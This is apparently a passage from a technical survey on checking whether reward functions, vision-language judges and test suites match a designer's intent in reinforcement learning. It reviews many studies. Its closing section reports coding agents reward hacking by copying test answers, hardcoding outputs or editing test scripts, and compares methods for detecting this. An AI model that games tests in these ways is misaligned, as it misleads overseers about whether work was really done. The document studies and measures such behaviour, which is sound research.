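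All participants could see the return their weights gave to both clips in each pair. Six also saw the coefficient, while the control group of five had to combine nearly the same information themselves. The craft landed on the pad in 63% of test runs with rewards from the group that saw the coefficient, against 20% with rewards from the control group. Those who saw the coefficient also reported a lower workload.

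The difference in landings is statistically significant (p = 0.042 in a one-sided test) but is based on very few people. The control group's 20% comes from one participant, whose reward succeeded 99% of the time, while the other four participants' rewards never succeeded. In the group with the coefficient, three rewards succeeded at least 99% of the time, and the others succeeded 60%, 17% and 0% of the time.

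The results for each participant also show that, in this task, only low coefficients reliably predicted the outcome. All four rewards with a coefficient of 0.61 or less failed completely. Among the higher coefficients, rewards with 0.62 and 0.64 succeeded almost every time, one with 0.68 never did, and one with 0.73 succeeded in 17% of runs.

The weights may explain this. The reward with a coefficient of 0.68 gave 10 for a safe landing and −10 for a crash, and subtracted 0.1 for each engine at every step it fired. Firing both engines for 100 steps therefore subtracts 20, which equals the difference between landing and crashing. The author who labelled the clips preferred a quick crash to one that wasted fuel by hovering first. A fuel penalty can therefore improve agreement on pairs of failures while making a careful landing score no better than a quick crash.

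The reward with a coefficient of 0.73 was instead hard to learn from because it was sparse, giving 1,000 for a safe landing and nothing for any other outcome. The coefficient doesn't reflect this, because it measures only how a reward ranks behaviour. The reward also gave the same amount for landing away from the pad as for landing on it.

### Learning the weights from preferences

Even with the coefficient, participants changed their weights 44 times on average. The study therefore also tested a way to find the weights automatically. The coefficient itself is hard to optimise because it changes in jumps, whenever a pair switches order. The authors' Soft-TAC smooths out the jumps by averaging this quantity over all pairs:

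y × tanh(α × (G₁ − G₂))

G₁ and G₂ are the returns of the two recordings, and y is 1 if the person preferred the first and −1 if they preferred the second. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, and α sets how steeply. A pair that the reward ranks correctly by a wide margin adds nearly 1, and a badly misranked pair adds nearly −1. The curve is almost flat in both cases, so small changes to the weights have little effect on what the pair adds. Cross-entropy, the usual method, still responds strongly to such changes when a pair is badly misranked.

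This makes Soft-TAC less sensitive to mistaken labels. But a large mismatch between the reward and a preference may come from a real fault in the reward rather than a mistaken label, and the method can't distinguish the two.

Rewards learned from the 148 Lunar Lander preferences succeeded in 70% of runs when learned with Soft-TAC and in 50% when learned with cross-entropy, a difference that could be due to chance. The simulator's reward succeeded in every run. In this experiment, neither participants nor an algorithm reliably recovered a reward as good as the simulator's from one person's choices.

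Preferences are more useful for qualities that have no obvious test of success. In Gran Turismo, judges watched videos of races and ranked them from most aggressive to most timid, which gave 118 pairs. Cars trained on the aggressive version of the learned reward tried to overtake, collided and left the track more often than cars trained on the timid version.

### The coefficient applied to model-written code

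These studies used rewards written by people or learned from their choices. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, applied the coefficient to code that Gemini 3 wrote from text. They had no human ranking and instead compared the code with an existing reward they treated as the truth. Gemini received either a realistic description of the objective, like one a careful person might write, or a very detailed one written by a model that had read the existing reward's code.

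They also tested their own system, EARS, in which an algorithm sets the weights instead of the model. Two copies of the model first agree on a few measurable quantities, such as the number of patients in a critical condition. The model then compares pairs of imagined outcomes based on the description, and the algorithm finds weights that fit the model's choices. The table gives the average coefficient over three attempts for five of the study's six objectives.

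| Objective | Code from realistic description | Code from detailed description | EARS with detailed description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic: speed only | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Traffic: speed and safe distances | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Insulin: mainly health risks | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Insulin: cost and risk of death | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Lockdown: strict, steady rules | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.71 |

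The detailed description left out little of the objective, so most of the loss behind the low scores in the second column must have occurred in turning the instruction into code. The traffic results suggest that the difficulty lies in trade-offs, since Gemini's code was perfect for speed alone and poor once it had to balance speed against safety. The results for the first insulin objective also suggest this, because the coefficient rose from 0.21 to 0.84 when the model compared outcomes instead of choosing weights. But EARS also chooses its reward terms differently, so the weights may not explain the whole gain.

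Even the perfect score doesn't rule out a loophole in Gemini's code, because the 500 runs behind each coefficient came from agents training on the true reward. Agents trained on Gemini's code would be the most likely to find a loophole, and none of their runs were included. A designer can reduce the risk of missing one by training a policy on the generated code, adding its runs to the recordings and recalculating the coefficient.

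### Unseen behaviour and disagreement

People who watch trained policies face the same problem, because a short clip is unlikely to include a rare event. After watching clips of up to 40 seconds, viewers ranked the car trained with REvolve's reward almost as high as the human driver. Hazra and colleagues then used the same reward code to train a car in heavier traffic. It lasted an average of 135 steps out of 1,000, while the human driver completed all 1,000. Hazra and colleagues suspect that the car's vision system failed to detect oncoming traffic, so the reward may not be the cause, but in either case the viewers' ranking did not predict the failure. Video also doesn't show everything that matters, such as how hard a robot hand is squeezing an object.

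EARS avoids the need for recordings by inventing outcomes, but some of these may be physically impossible. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave open whether people can compare impossible outcomes sensibly.

People also differ in how finely they judge. For a test on a simulated robot arm, Muslimani and colleagues collected ratings from seven people and converted them into pairwise comparisons, dropping ties. Two of these people each gave 159 ratings, enough for 12,561 possible pairs. One gave different ratings in 73% of the pairs and the other in 89%. The researchers trained a separate reward for each person instead of merging their views. This preserves real differences between people, but the designer must decide whose reward to use.

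Disagreement between people also limits how high a coefficient we can expect. Ten people compared Gran Turismo videos without knowing which agent was which, and they agreed with one another 78.5% of the time. If there are no ties, reward code that exactly reproduced one person's choices would therefore have an average coefficient of only about 0.785 − 0.215 = 0.57 against another person's.

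## Can a vision-language model judge whether behaviour fits the instruction?

People who watch trained policies can catch faults that no fixed check covers, but a search may produce hundreds of policies to watch. Several systems therefore use a vision-language model instead, giving it the instruction and recordings of the policies. The model either scores one recording at a time or compares two and picks the better one.

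A single score can be a yes or no, a probability of success, or a grade. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) uses grades from 1, when nothing relevant to the task has changed, to 5, when the final state meets every requirement. Such grades can serve directly as a reward. Choosing the better of two recordings gives only a relative ranking, as it does with human evaluators, but the judge doesn't have to apply the same standard to every recording. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* uses pairs because a slightly wrong description does little harm if the judge can still tell which driver did better.

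### From choices to a ranking

The Bradley–Terry model turns pairwise choices into a ranking. It gives each policy i a positive strength sᵢ and assumes that

P(judge prefers i to j) = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ)

Fitting a Bradley–Terry model means finding the strengths that make the observed choices most probable. Suppose a judge prefers A to B in three comparisons out of four, prefers B to C in three out of four, and never compares A with C. Strengths of 9, 3 and 1 fit these choices exactly and imply that the judge would prefer A to C 90% of the time. The Elo formula expresses the same model on a logarithmic scale, where a threefold difference in strength equals 191 points. Elo scores depend on the order of the comparisons, but a Bradley–Terry fit does not, because it uses all of them at once.

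If the judge compares every pair exactly once, the Bradley–Terry model ranks policies by their number of wins. The Gran Turismo search does this with five policies, in ten comparisons. If the judge picks A over B, B over C and C over A, and all three over D and E, then A, B and C have three wins each and equal strengths, so the choice of a winner is arbitrary.

### A search without a fitness function

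GT Sophy is a superhuman agent for the realistic racing game Gran Turismo 7, and experts refined its reward over a long period. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* tried to match GT Sophy from a deliberately vague instruction to win races while obeying the rules and showing good sportsmanship. The search used no fitness function.

Each search had four rounds. GPT-4o wrote ten reward functions per round, and a filter kept the five with the highest trajectory alignment coefficients, measured against the judge's choices in earlier rounds. The system trained a car on each of the five for 300 epochs. GPT-4.1 then compared every pair of cars. One of the researchers watched the winner and wrote comments, which GPT-4o used to revise the reward. After the last round, the system trained a car on the winning reward for the full 1,500 epochs.

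A recorded race lasts 10 to 30 minutes, too long for a single query, so the judge covers only the first lap or the first three minutes, whichever ends sooner. Later events, such as a collision in the third lap, don't affect its choice. It views the footage in 15-second clips at ten frames per second. For each clip, GPT-4.1 receives frames from both cars and the game's data for every frame, then describes and compares the driving. In a final query, the judge reads only these descriptions and picks a car, with no option to declare a tie.

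The researchers tested each finished car in four-lap races against 19 of the game's built-in opponents, with the new car starting last. They limited how long a car could spend touching other cars or off the track, using the highest values among five GT Sophy agents, so GT Sophy passed by definition. Any car that exceeded these limits counted as finishing last.

| Procedure | Searches meeting the limits | Searches beating GT Sophy | Best car's distance from the leader |
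|---|---|---|---|
| Model judge and human comments | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 243 m |
| Human comments, one reward per round | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 269 m |
| Model judge and model-written comments | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 320 m |

GT Sophy averaged 318 m from the leader, and a human expert with 25 years of experience averaged 549 m.

The first and third procedures used the same kind of judge, so the drop from 10 to 3 comes from replacing one person's comments. Most of the failing cars probably spent too long in collisions or off the track. The second procedure had no judge and still met the limits in 8 searches. The difference between 8 and 10 could easily be chance, so the experiment doesn't establish that the judge made the cars better behaved. The judge let the search try more rewards without more human work, which may explain the better racing results.

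A car could also drive recklessly in its worst races and still meet the test's limits, because the researchers ran 100 races per policy but kept only the middle half by performance.

### How often did the judge agree with people?

To check the judge, ten people familiar with the game each labelled 20 to 30 pairs of videos from the searches. The researchers then compared these labels with the choices GPT-4.1 made when given different kinds of input.

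| Compared with a person's choice | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Another person | 78.5% |
| GPT-4.1 with video and game data | 74.1% |
| GPT-4.1 with game data only | 71.5% |
| GPT-4.1 with video only | 63.0% |

Random choices would agree with people half the time. When GPT-4.1 saw only the video, as the people did, its agreement with them exceeded chance by less than half as much as their agreement with each other did. Adding video to the game data raised its agreement by less than three percentage points. GPT-4.1 therefore relied mostly on the game data in this study, and a robot in an ordinary room doesn't provide such a precise record of its collisions.

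A good judge could exceed the 78.5% that the study treats as an upper bound. If people split 88 to 12 on every pair, two of them would agree about 79% of the time (0.88² + 0.12²), while a judge that always sided with the majority would agree with each person 88% of the time. So the gap between GPT-4.1 and an ideal judge may be as large as 14 points instead of 4.

The filter probably contributed little, because the alignment coefficient needed about 100 choices to be a useful guide in this game. Each search made ten choices per round, so the filter had at most 30 choices to use when it last ran. Even with more data, the coefficient would have measured agreement with GPT-4.1 rather than with the designer.

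### Resemblance to the expert's reward

A reward's similarity to GT Sophy's reward hardly predicted how well the car trained on it raced. Cars trained on more similar rewards tended to finish slightly higher, but the correlation between similarity and finishing place (counting first place as 0) was only −0.177, so similarity accounts for about 3% of the variation.

The generated rewards were mostly variations on one design. All 200 included terms for avoiding collisions, staying on the track and moving forward. When the researchers adjusted the weights, the average correlation with their best generated reward rose to nearly 1. They then retrained cars on two poor rewards with adjusted weights. One improved, but the other finished higher and collided more, so a near-perfect correlation with a good reward did not rule out worse driving.

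The researchers also asked for two behaviours that nobody had attempted with reinforcement learning in the game, racing in reverse and drifting as much as possible. After a single search for each, people judged that the cars did both. This judgement was the only evidence, because there was no expert reward or GT Sophy to use as a benchmark, and the researchers say they cannot tell how close either car came to the best possible driving.

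### When an agent trains on the judge's verdicts

In Gran Turismo, the judge only chose between finished policies, and the cars never trained on its choices. A judge's mistakes matter far more when its verdicts are the reward, because the policy can learn to exploit them. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to put a nut on a peg, with a vision-language model deciding whether it had succeeded. Over five training runs, the reward from the judge kept rising, but the robot never completed the task. The judge often reported success too early, for example when the robot had only picked up the nut.

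Their remedy, Demo2Reward, rewrites the judge's instruction before training begins. It needs 3 to 10 demonstrations, with a human label for success at every step. Cutting each demonstration off at every step produces many short clips, most of which show an unfinished task. A second model looks at the judge's errors on these clips and proposes a new instruction, which replaces the old one if it raises this score:

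score = share of failures recognised + 0.01 × share of successes recognised

On a task where the robot moves a can, the judge given the original instruction recognised every success but also approved 26.1% of the unfinished clips, for a score of 0.739 + 0.010 = 0.749. With the best new instruction, it approved no unfinished clips but recognised only 68.8% of successes, for a score of 1.007. A judge that always answered "no" would score 1.000, and the procedure can get stuck on instructions that produce such a judge. Gumbsch and colleagues therefore run it several times with different starting points and models, and keep the best result.

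Missing almost a third of successes is acceptable, because success still has the highest expected return if successful runs earn the reward 69% of the time and failed runs never do. A judge that approves a half-finished task, however, gives the robot the same reward for less work. With the new instructions, robots succeeded more often in simulation, by up to 40%. A physical robot trained this way to put a lid on a pot did about as well as one trained with a hand-written success criterion, though this was one task with three training runs.

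The result of zero false approvals probably makes the method look better than it is, because it comes from the same three demonstrations that guided the rewriting. Those clips show a good attempt that stops early and don't include the strange behaviour a robot may discover in training. The new instructions can also be harder for a person to check. One described a blue stick as red, apparently because it looked red to the judge when the gripper held it.

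False approvals do the most harm when success is rare. *OSCAR* (2026), a paper on generating robot videos, tested GPT-5 on 100 clips of real robots, half of them successful. GPT-5 recognised 66% of the successes and wrongly approved 10% of the failures. If only 5 runs in 100 succeeded, as may happen early in training, GPT-5 would at the same rates approve 3.3 successes and 9.5 failures on average, so about three in four of its approvals would be wrong.

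### How accurate are judges of robot videos?

Recent benchmarks compare the verdicts of vision-language judges with recorded outcomes. Most report balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on successes and on failures, so guessing scores 50%. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) tested several of the latest models and a smaller open model trained for the task.

| Judge | One robot type, 268 attempts | Other labs and robots, 459 attempts |
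|---|---|---|
| RoboJev-27B | 95.2% | 78.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.3% | 77.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 92.8% | 79.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.9% | 73.9% |

The second collection is probably just harder to judge than the first. RoboJev and the three general models all did worse on it by a similar amount, even though Chen had trained only RoboJev on other recordings from the first collection. The general models received only four frames per attempt, against at least ten for RoboJev, and might do better with more. Some videos don't show a clear outcome, including 65 of the 200 public recordings that one person labelled for the study.

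In *FailBench*, Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) looked for the causes of error in 2,197 attempts from 14 sources. The best of their 13 judges, Gemini 3 Flash, had an average balanced accuracy of 77%. Judges did well when the outcome depended on which object had moved, and badly when it depended on contact, such as whether a peg was fully in its hole. None exceeded 60% on assembly tasks of this kind.

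The errors also tended to favour success. When the evidence was unclear, Gemma 4, the model whose reasoning the researchers read, tended to judge the task successful unless it found proof of failure. In one case it described an apple as clearly visible in an empty bowl. Longer reasoning didn't help, since its wrong answers came with more reasoning than its right ones. Cropping the video to the part that showed the outcome raised Gemini's balanced accuracy from 77.3% to 79.7%, but it spoiled 160 verdicts while correcting 223. In the *OSCAR* test, GPT-5's errors tended to favour failure, so a designer can't assume the direction of a judge's bias.

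Special training doesn't reliably solve the problem. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues tested 22 models on 2,831 robot videos and found none that was good across all tasks. Their own model, RoboReward 8B, came first, with an average error of 0.67 on the five-point scale, compared with 0.89 for the model it was trained from. But on FailBench, which draws on other sources, RoboReward 8B had a balanced accuracy of 62%, compared with 68% for the original model. All five specialised judges in that comparison did worse than the models they came from, though two of the differences were negligible.

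A judge's accuracy matters for training. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues compared versions of a judge on three simulated tasks and found a correlation of 0.83 between a version's accuracy and the success of policies trained on its grades. They also trained a physical robot arm with three sources of reward and tested each policy 20 times.

| Source of reward | Moving a toy monkey | Opening a drawer |
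|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Human | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

This is encouraging for a judge that had never seen either task. But when Gumbsch and colleagues used RoboReward's grades to train robots on four simulated tasks, the robots almost never succeeded, so a good result in one setting is weak evidence that the judge will work in another.

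These benchmarks mainly test whether the robot reached its goal. A judge that recognises an open drawer may still overlook how the robot opened it. The Gran Turismo comparison is closer to the harder question of how a task was done, because driving manners counted as well as winning.

### Errors that the writer and the judge share

A judge is most useful when it catches errors that the reward-writing model missed. If the same model does both jobs, it may misinterpret the instruction both times. For example, if the instruction is to open a cabinet, the model might write code that rewards only the door's angle, then approve a robot that wrenches the door by its edge, because it didn't interpret the instruction as requiring the handle. Both models in the Gran Turismo search came from OpenAI, as did the models that wrote and rated the rewards in the RDA study.

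Navasardyan and colleagues measured how much judges' errors overlap. For each pair of judges, they took the attempts that at least one judge got wrong and calculated the share that both got wrong. This overlap averaged 0.28 across all pairs. Two sizes of Qwen3-VL, an open model family, had an overlap of 0.40. At their error rates of roughly 31% and 35%, independent errors would give an overlap of about 0.20. The larger Qwen3-VL model overlapped almost as much with OpenAI's GPT-4o, at 0.34, compared with about 0.19 if their errors were independent.

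Choosing a judge from another company therefore removes only part of the problem, probably because some videos are hard for every model. Combining judges helps little for the same reason. In that test, a majority vote of the best three scored 78%, compared with 76% for the best one alone. Chen raises a related concern about RoboJev, whose training labels for public videos came from cases where GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol agreed. Those labels can still contain errors that both models make.

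The overlap figures compare judges only with other judges. They show that models misperceive the same videos, but these studies do not test whether a writer and a judge also misread the same instructions.

A single model can still correct its own reward code if it has independent evidence. In *AgenticRL* (Khan, Yaqoot and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 writes reward code for a drone, analyses the trained policy and rewrites the code. Success rates on five tasks ranged from 50% to 62% without the analysis and from 93% to 100% with it. The analysis starts from measured collisions and landing errors. Coded checks decide whether a flight succeeded, so GPT-5.5 can't count a crash as a success even if it misjudges the cause.

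### Correcting a judge with human labels

The case for model judges is that they are improving and that a designer can measure their errors. In FailBench, GPT-4o (2024) had an average balanced accuracy of 69%, eight points below Gemini 3 Flash (late 2025). If a judge's error rates are known, its verdicts can give a useful estimate of a success rate even when many of them are wrong.

Suppose GPT-5, with the error rates from the *OSCAR* test, approves 40% of a policy's runs. If p is the true success rate, then

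0.66p + 0.10(1 − p) = 0.40

which gives p = 0.54. The policy is better than the judge's verdicts suggest. The estimate is rough, because the false approval rate comes from only 50 failures and could plausibly lie anywhere from 4% to 21%. Over that range, p runs from 0.58 down to 0.42. A few hundred labels would narrow it considerably, and would still take far less work than watching every run.

The correction assumes the error rates stay the same, but they can change with the setting. RoboJev's stated probabilities differed from the actual success rates by about 3 percentage points on the robot type it had trained on, and by about 15 on recordings from other labs. Chen therefore suggests using labelled examples from the new setting to choose the threshold for success. Rewording the instruction may also change a judge's verdicts. Chen mentions this as a known weakness of such models but did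 not test it.

A search also changes the judge's error rates, because it favours policies the judge approves. If the judge approves 10% of ordinary failures, it will approve a larger share of the failures that survive several rounds of selection. Labels collected before the search don't measure this increase, so a designer needs new labels for the policies the search has just produced, especially those the judge rates highest, where mistaken approvals are concentrated.

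## How is faithfulness measured when the reward code is a set of tests for another language model?

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models that write programs or operate software tools. The policy is then the language model itself, and the reward code is usually a test suite, which runs each submitted program on chosen inputs:

```python
def reward(program, tests):
    return 1 if all(program(x) == y for x, y in tests) else 0
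```

When a task changes something, such as a booking or a bank record, a program checks the result instead. Language models increasingly write these tests and checkers too. *CodeMidas* (2026) trains coding agents on rewards from synthesised tests alone. In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026), a language model writes both the tasks for a web agent and the programs that check whether it completed them.

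This kind of reward has only two values, so it is faithful to the task text if it accepts every answer the text allows and rejects every answer it forbids. The function above can be unfaithful even when all its expected outputs are correct. If the task is to list jobs in any order that respects their dependencies, several orders may be right, but `program(x) == y` accepts only the one stored in `y`.

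### Two error rates

Researchers measure faithfulness by running the tests on answers already known to be right or wrong. The true positive rate is the share of right answers that the tests accept, and the true negative rate is the share of wrong answers that they reject. Both rates are necessary, because tests that reject every answer have a true negative rate of 100%.

As with GPT-5's verdicts on robot videos, many rewarded answers may be wrong if right answers are rare, even when the tests accept most right answers and reject most wrong ones. Suppose the tests accept 95% of right answers and reject 90% of wrong ones, and the model gets one answer in ten right. Out of 1,000 answers, the tests accept 95 of the 100 right ones and 90 of the 900 wrong ones, so 90 of the 185 rewarded answers, or about 49%, are wrong.

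| Share of answers that are right | Right answers rewarded, per 1,000 | Wrong answers rewarded, per 1,000 | Share of rewards that go to wrong answers | Trajectory alignment coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 475 | 50 | 10% | 0.85 |
| 1 in 10 | 95 | 90 | 49% | 0.66 |
| 1 in 100 | 9.5 | 99 | 91% | 0.27 |

The last column compares the test results with the true labels. The tests are the same in every row, so a suite that works well for a strong model may mislead a weak one.

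### Tests for old contest problems

Most of the labelled answers come from programming contests, whose websites usually keep their official tests private but publish submissions with verdicts. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) used problems from these contests to build the training collection CodeContests, and added tests by altering existing inputs. The paper estimated that the extra tests and some filtering cut the collection's false positive rate from 62% to 4%.

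The opposite error was common. In *CodeContests+*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran 1.72 million labelled submissions for 10,166 of these problems. On more than 4,000 problems, the old tests rejected at least 90% of the correct programs and at least 90% of the incorrect ones. Many test inputs broke the rules of the problem, for example by including a loop in a set of dependencies that should have none. Problems with several correct answers also had no program to recognise them all.

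Wang and colleagues therefore had a language model write three programs for each problem. A generator produces inputs, a validator rejects inputs that break the problem's rules, and a checker tests whether an output is acceptable. The expected outputs come from a program already known to be right. The new tests nearly doubled the number of problems on which both rates were high.

*HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) concentrated on wrong programs that look right. In its example, a program must add up the distances from every point in a tree to its root. A naive program retraces each path separately. This takes roughly a million steps on a random tree with 100,000 points, but about five billion if the points form a single chain, which exceeds the time limit. Random tests would rarely include a chain, so GPT-4o first describes flawed programs that someone might write, then writes generators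 for inputs that would defeat them. For programs written by a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, adding these inputs raised the share of accepted programs that were correct from 65% to 79%, and barely changed the share of correct programs that were accepted.

He and colleagues also tested programs by three models on the same 1,253 problems, which shows how much the results depend on the model that wrote the programs. For the hardest problems, the table gives the share of accepted programs that were wrong. TACO is an older collection for which a language model wrote the test inputs directly.

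| Author of the programs | HardTests | TACO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 44% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 40% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 37% |

Part of this difference is the base-rate effect from the worked example, since weaker models get fewer answers right. The models may also make different mistakes.

### How far to trust the measured rates

Later systems use the labelled programs to improve the tests as well as to measure them. In *CodeContests-O*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write tests, run them on programs known to be right or wrong, and revise them up to three times in response to the errors. The revisions raised the share of right programs accepted from 86.0% to 89.4%, and the share of wrong programs rejected from 89.4% to 90.9%. The final rates come from the whole pool of programs, including those that had guided the revisions, so the tests may do worse on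 new programs.

In *CodeHacker*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave a model the code of wrong programs that had passed the CodeContests+ tests and had it look for an input that would break each one. The resulting tests raised the true negative rate from 85.7% to 96.3% on problems with a single right output. They target known programs, so this gain may not carry over fully to new programs either.

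The true positive rate fell from 96.0% to 95.9%. Shi and colleagues argue that the newly rejected programs had hidden bugs, so their "correct" labels were wrong. This is plausible, because expert programmers inspected 600 of the new tests and found them all valid. If so, the labels are only as reliable as the contest's own tests.

The two studies measured some of the same test collections and got very different results.

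| Tests | Right programs accepted (Cai) | Wrong programs rejected (Cai) | Right programs accepted (Shi) | Wrong programs rejected (Shi) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 85.2% | 81.5% | 99.0% | 76.3% |
| HardTests | 68.1% | 89.2% | 98.3% | 79.3% |

Shi and colleagues removed invalid inputs before measuring, and their figures here cover only problems with a single right output. An invalid input can make any program fail, which lowers the true positive rate but makes the tests seem better at catching wrong programs. The rates probably also depend on which problems and programs are chosen. A published rate therefore applies to a test suite combined with a particular set of programs and a method of checking outputs.

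### Do better tests produce better models?

Cai and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on several collections and tested it on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent contest problems. The model solved 34.6% of the problems after training with the team's own tests, 29.6% with the largest version of CodeContests+ and 27.1% with the original CodeContests. Wang and colleagues found smaller gains for a stronger model. Its success rate rose from 78.6% with the old tests to 81.2% with their new ones on medium problems, and from 32.9% to 34.0% on hard problems.

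*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) reports a more tightly controlled experiment that found almost no benefit from larger test sets. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 simple Python tasks, using either the original tests, about three per task, or a separate set of about 105 per task. Everything else was the same, including the five random seeds. After 400 training steps, models trained with the larger sets scored only 0.2 percentage points higher on new tasks, with an upper confidence limit of 0.75 points.

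This is surprising because the errors were of a harmful kind. A weak test suite accepts the same wrong program every time, so its errors don't average out over many attempts, as random ones would tend to. Zhang audited all 2,821 rewarded programs that had failed the larger test set and confirmed bugs in 48% of them. But the untrained model already wrote the same kinds of wrong program, and they did not become more common during training. Apparently the model was being rewarded for mistakes it already made rather than learning to exploit the tests.

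Zhang limits the conclusion to small models and short training runs. The contest problems were also much harder, so a larger share of the rewards there may have gone to wrong answers. Weak tests therefore seem to be more harmful in some settings than in others, and the error rates alone don't predict how harmful they will be.

### Checkers written from the task text alone

All the contest systems start with a program known to be correct. Most new tasks have no such program, so a model has to work out from the text and the software environment what counts as success. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on this by having each write checkers for 222 tasks. The tasks involved choosing the right tool calls, changing the state of a system such as a bank's records, or repairing code. The researchers then ran the checkers on 4,993 hidden answers, including unusual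 but valid solutions and deliberate attempts to cheat.

| Model that wrote the checkers | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.4% | 94.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.7% | 86.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 70.2% | 83.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.7% | 82.5% |

Every model's checkers were better at rejecting wrong answers than at accepting right ones. On tasks that change the state of a system, they accepted only 28% of right answers on average.

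In one banking task, GPT-6 Astra wrote a checker whose list of permitted tools left out a harmless query that the task allowed. The checker rejected all nine valid answers because they all used that query. The model had tried the checker on its own answer, but that answer didn't use the query either, and the trial run failed for another reason. In other cases, the model's own answer passed only because it made the same unstated assumption as the checker.

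In the records that Yin and colleagues analysed, about nine in ten wrongful rejections came from checkers that rejected every answer to their task. These rejections damage training less than one might expect from the low acceptance rates. Common training methods compare each answer's reward with the average for other answers to the same task, so when a checker rejects them all, the model learns nothing from that task. A checker that accepts one valid method and rejects another does more harm, because it trains the model to avoid the second.

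Human-written checkers have faults too. Yin and colleagues began with 267 tasks and dropped 45 because the original benchmark's checker or answer key was defective. In 35 of those 45, the program that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes.

### When the tests require more than the text

Tests for repairing real software usually come from the change that originally fixed the problem, so they can depend on details of that fix. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) describes a task to add a missing option to a program's help message. A repair that printed the option correctly earned no reward because the test also required the function `usage()` to return the message as a string, which the task description did not mention. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) cites a task whose tests import a helper function, `get_annotation`, that the description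 never names. It also cites tests that check for fixes to other problems the description does not mention.

Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, asked Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol to find tests that enforce unstated details. Both models flagged 89% of the faulty tasks that human audits had identified and 4% of the sound ones. Both also flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of software repairs, and 35% in the newer SWE-bench Pro. Correcting for the two error rates, in the same way as for a video judge, changes these figures only slightly, to 22% and 36%, assuming the judges are as accurate on both benchmarks as on the audited tasks.

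Aggarwal and Hu then relaxed the tests on the flagged tasks, and 61% of 2,186 repairs that had failed passed. Some of these repairs may still be wrong, since the relaxed tests check less. But many of the failures were evidently due to requirements that the models could not have inferred.

A person's intent can be lost when it is written as a vague instruction, or when the instruction is clear but the tests don't match it. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the Qwen Team, uses a model judge to check the instruction's clarity and its match with the tests separately. The judge agreed well with human labels on clarity, with F1 scores (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 91% to 95%. It scored only 75% to 81% on the match between instruction and tests, even though it could run the code. It did best when shown the original fix.

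### EvilGenie: catching programs that only pass the tests

Tests can also accept a program that makes no real attempt to solve the problem. In *EVILGENIE*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave coding agents 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems in a folder where they could easily cheat by reading the test cases, copying the answers into their programs, or editing the script that ran the tests. Gabor and colleagues compared three ways of detecting this: running up to ten hidden tests per problem, checking whether the test files had changed, and showing the finished program to a model judge. A person reviewed the submissions that any method flagged.

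The hidden tests missed about half of the confirmed cases. Some agents copied only a few answers and failed even the visible tests, so the hidden ones added no information. Of the 14 submissions that passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one, four were false alarms: honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Three programs by Claude Code passed every test without solving the problem in general. Such a program might calculate the answer for small inputs and print 0 for large ones, which works if the tests contain few large inputs whose answer isn't 0.

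Checking for changed files caught no wrong answers. Gemini CLI was the only agent to change the files. It deleted them five times after its program had passed, apparently to tidy up, and once edited the script although its program was correct.

The model judges did best. On the 145 problems with clear requirements, GPT-5 found every confirmed case of cheating by Codex and Claude Code, with one false alarm, and GPT-4.1 made no errors. But there were only 12 confirmed cases across all the problems, and people did not systematically review submissions that no method had flagged, so a trick that fooled every method would probably have been counted as an honest attempt.

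### When the label depends on whose intent counts

The other nine problems were ambiguous because their tests either rejected answers that the text allowed or contradicted the text. Agents cheated far more often on these problems.

| Agent | Cheating on 145 clear problems | Cheating on 9 ambiguous problems |
|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5) | 0.7% | 44% |
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | 2.1% | 33% |
| Gemini CLI (2.5 Pro) | 0.7% | 22% |

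One problem asks for any pair of numbers that meets certain conditions. When the input is 1, any pair (A, 1) is correct if A is a positive whole number up to 10¹⁸, but the test accepts only (20250126, 1). Almost the only way to pass is to copy that number from the test file.

Gabor and colleagues count such copying as reward hacking. However, if the text expresses the designer's intent, (20250126, 1) is a good answer, so a program that prints it and solves all other inputs properly does what the text asks, and the test is at fault. If the tests express the intent, the agent has found out what the designer wanted by the only means available. The copying is clearly wrong only if the designer also cares how the agent got its answer.

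A test may instead require an answer that the text forbids, such as 0 where the text asks for positive numbers. An agent then has to violate either the text or the test. Gabor and colleagues point out that in ordinary software work, the user may expect the agent to correct a faulty test.

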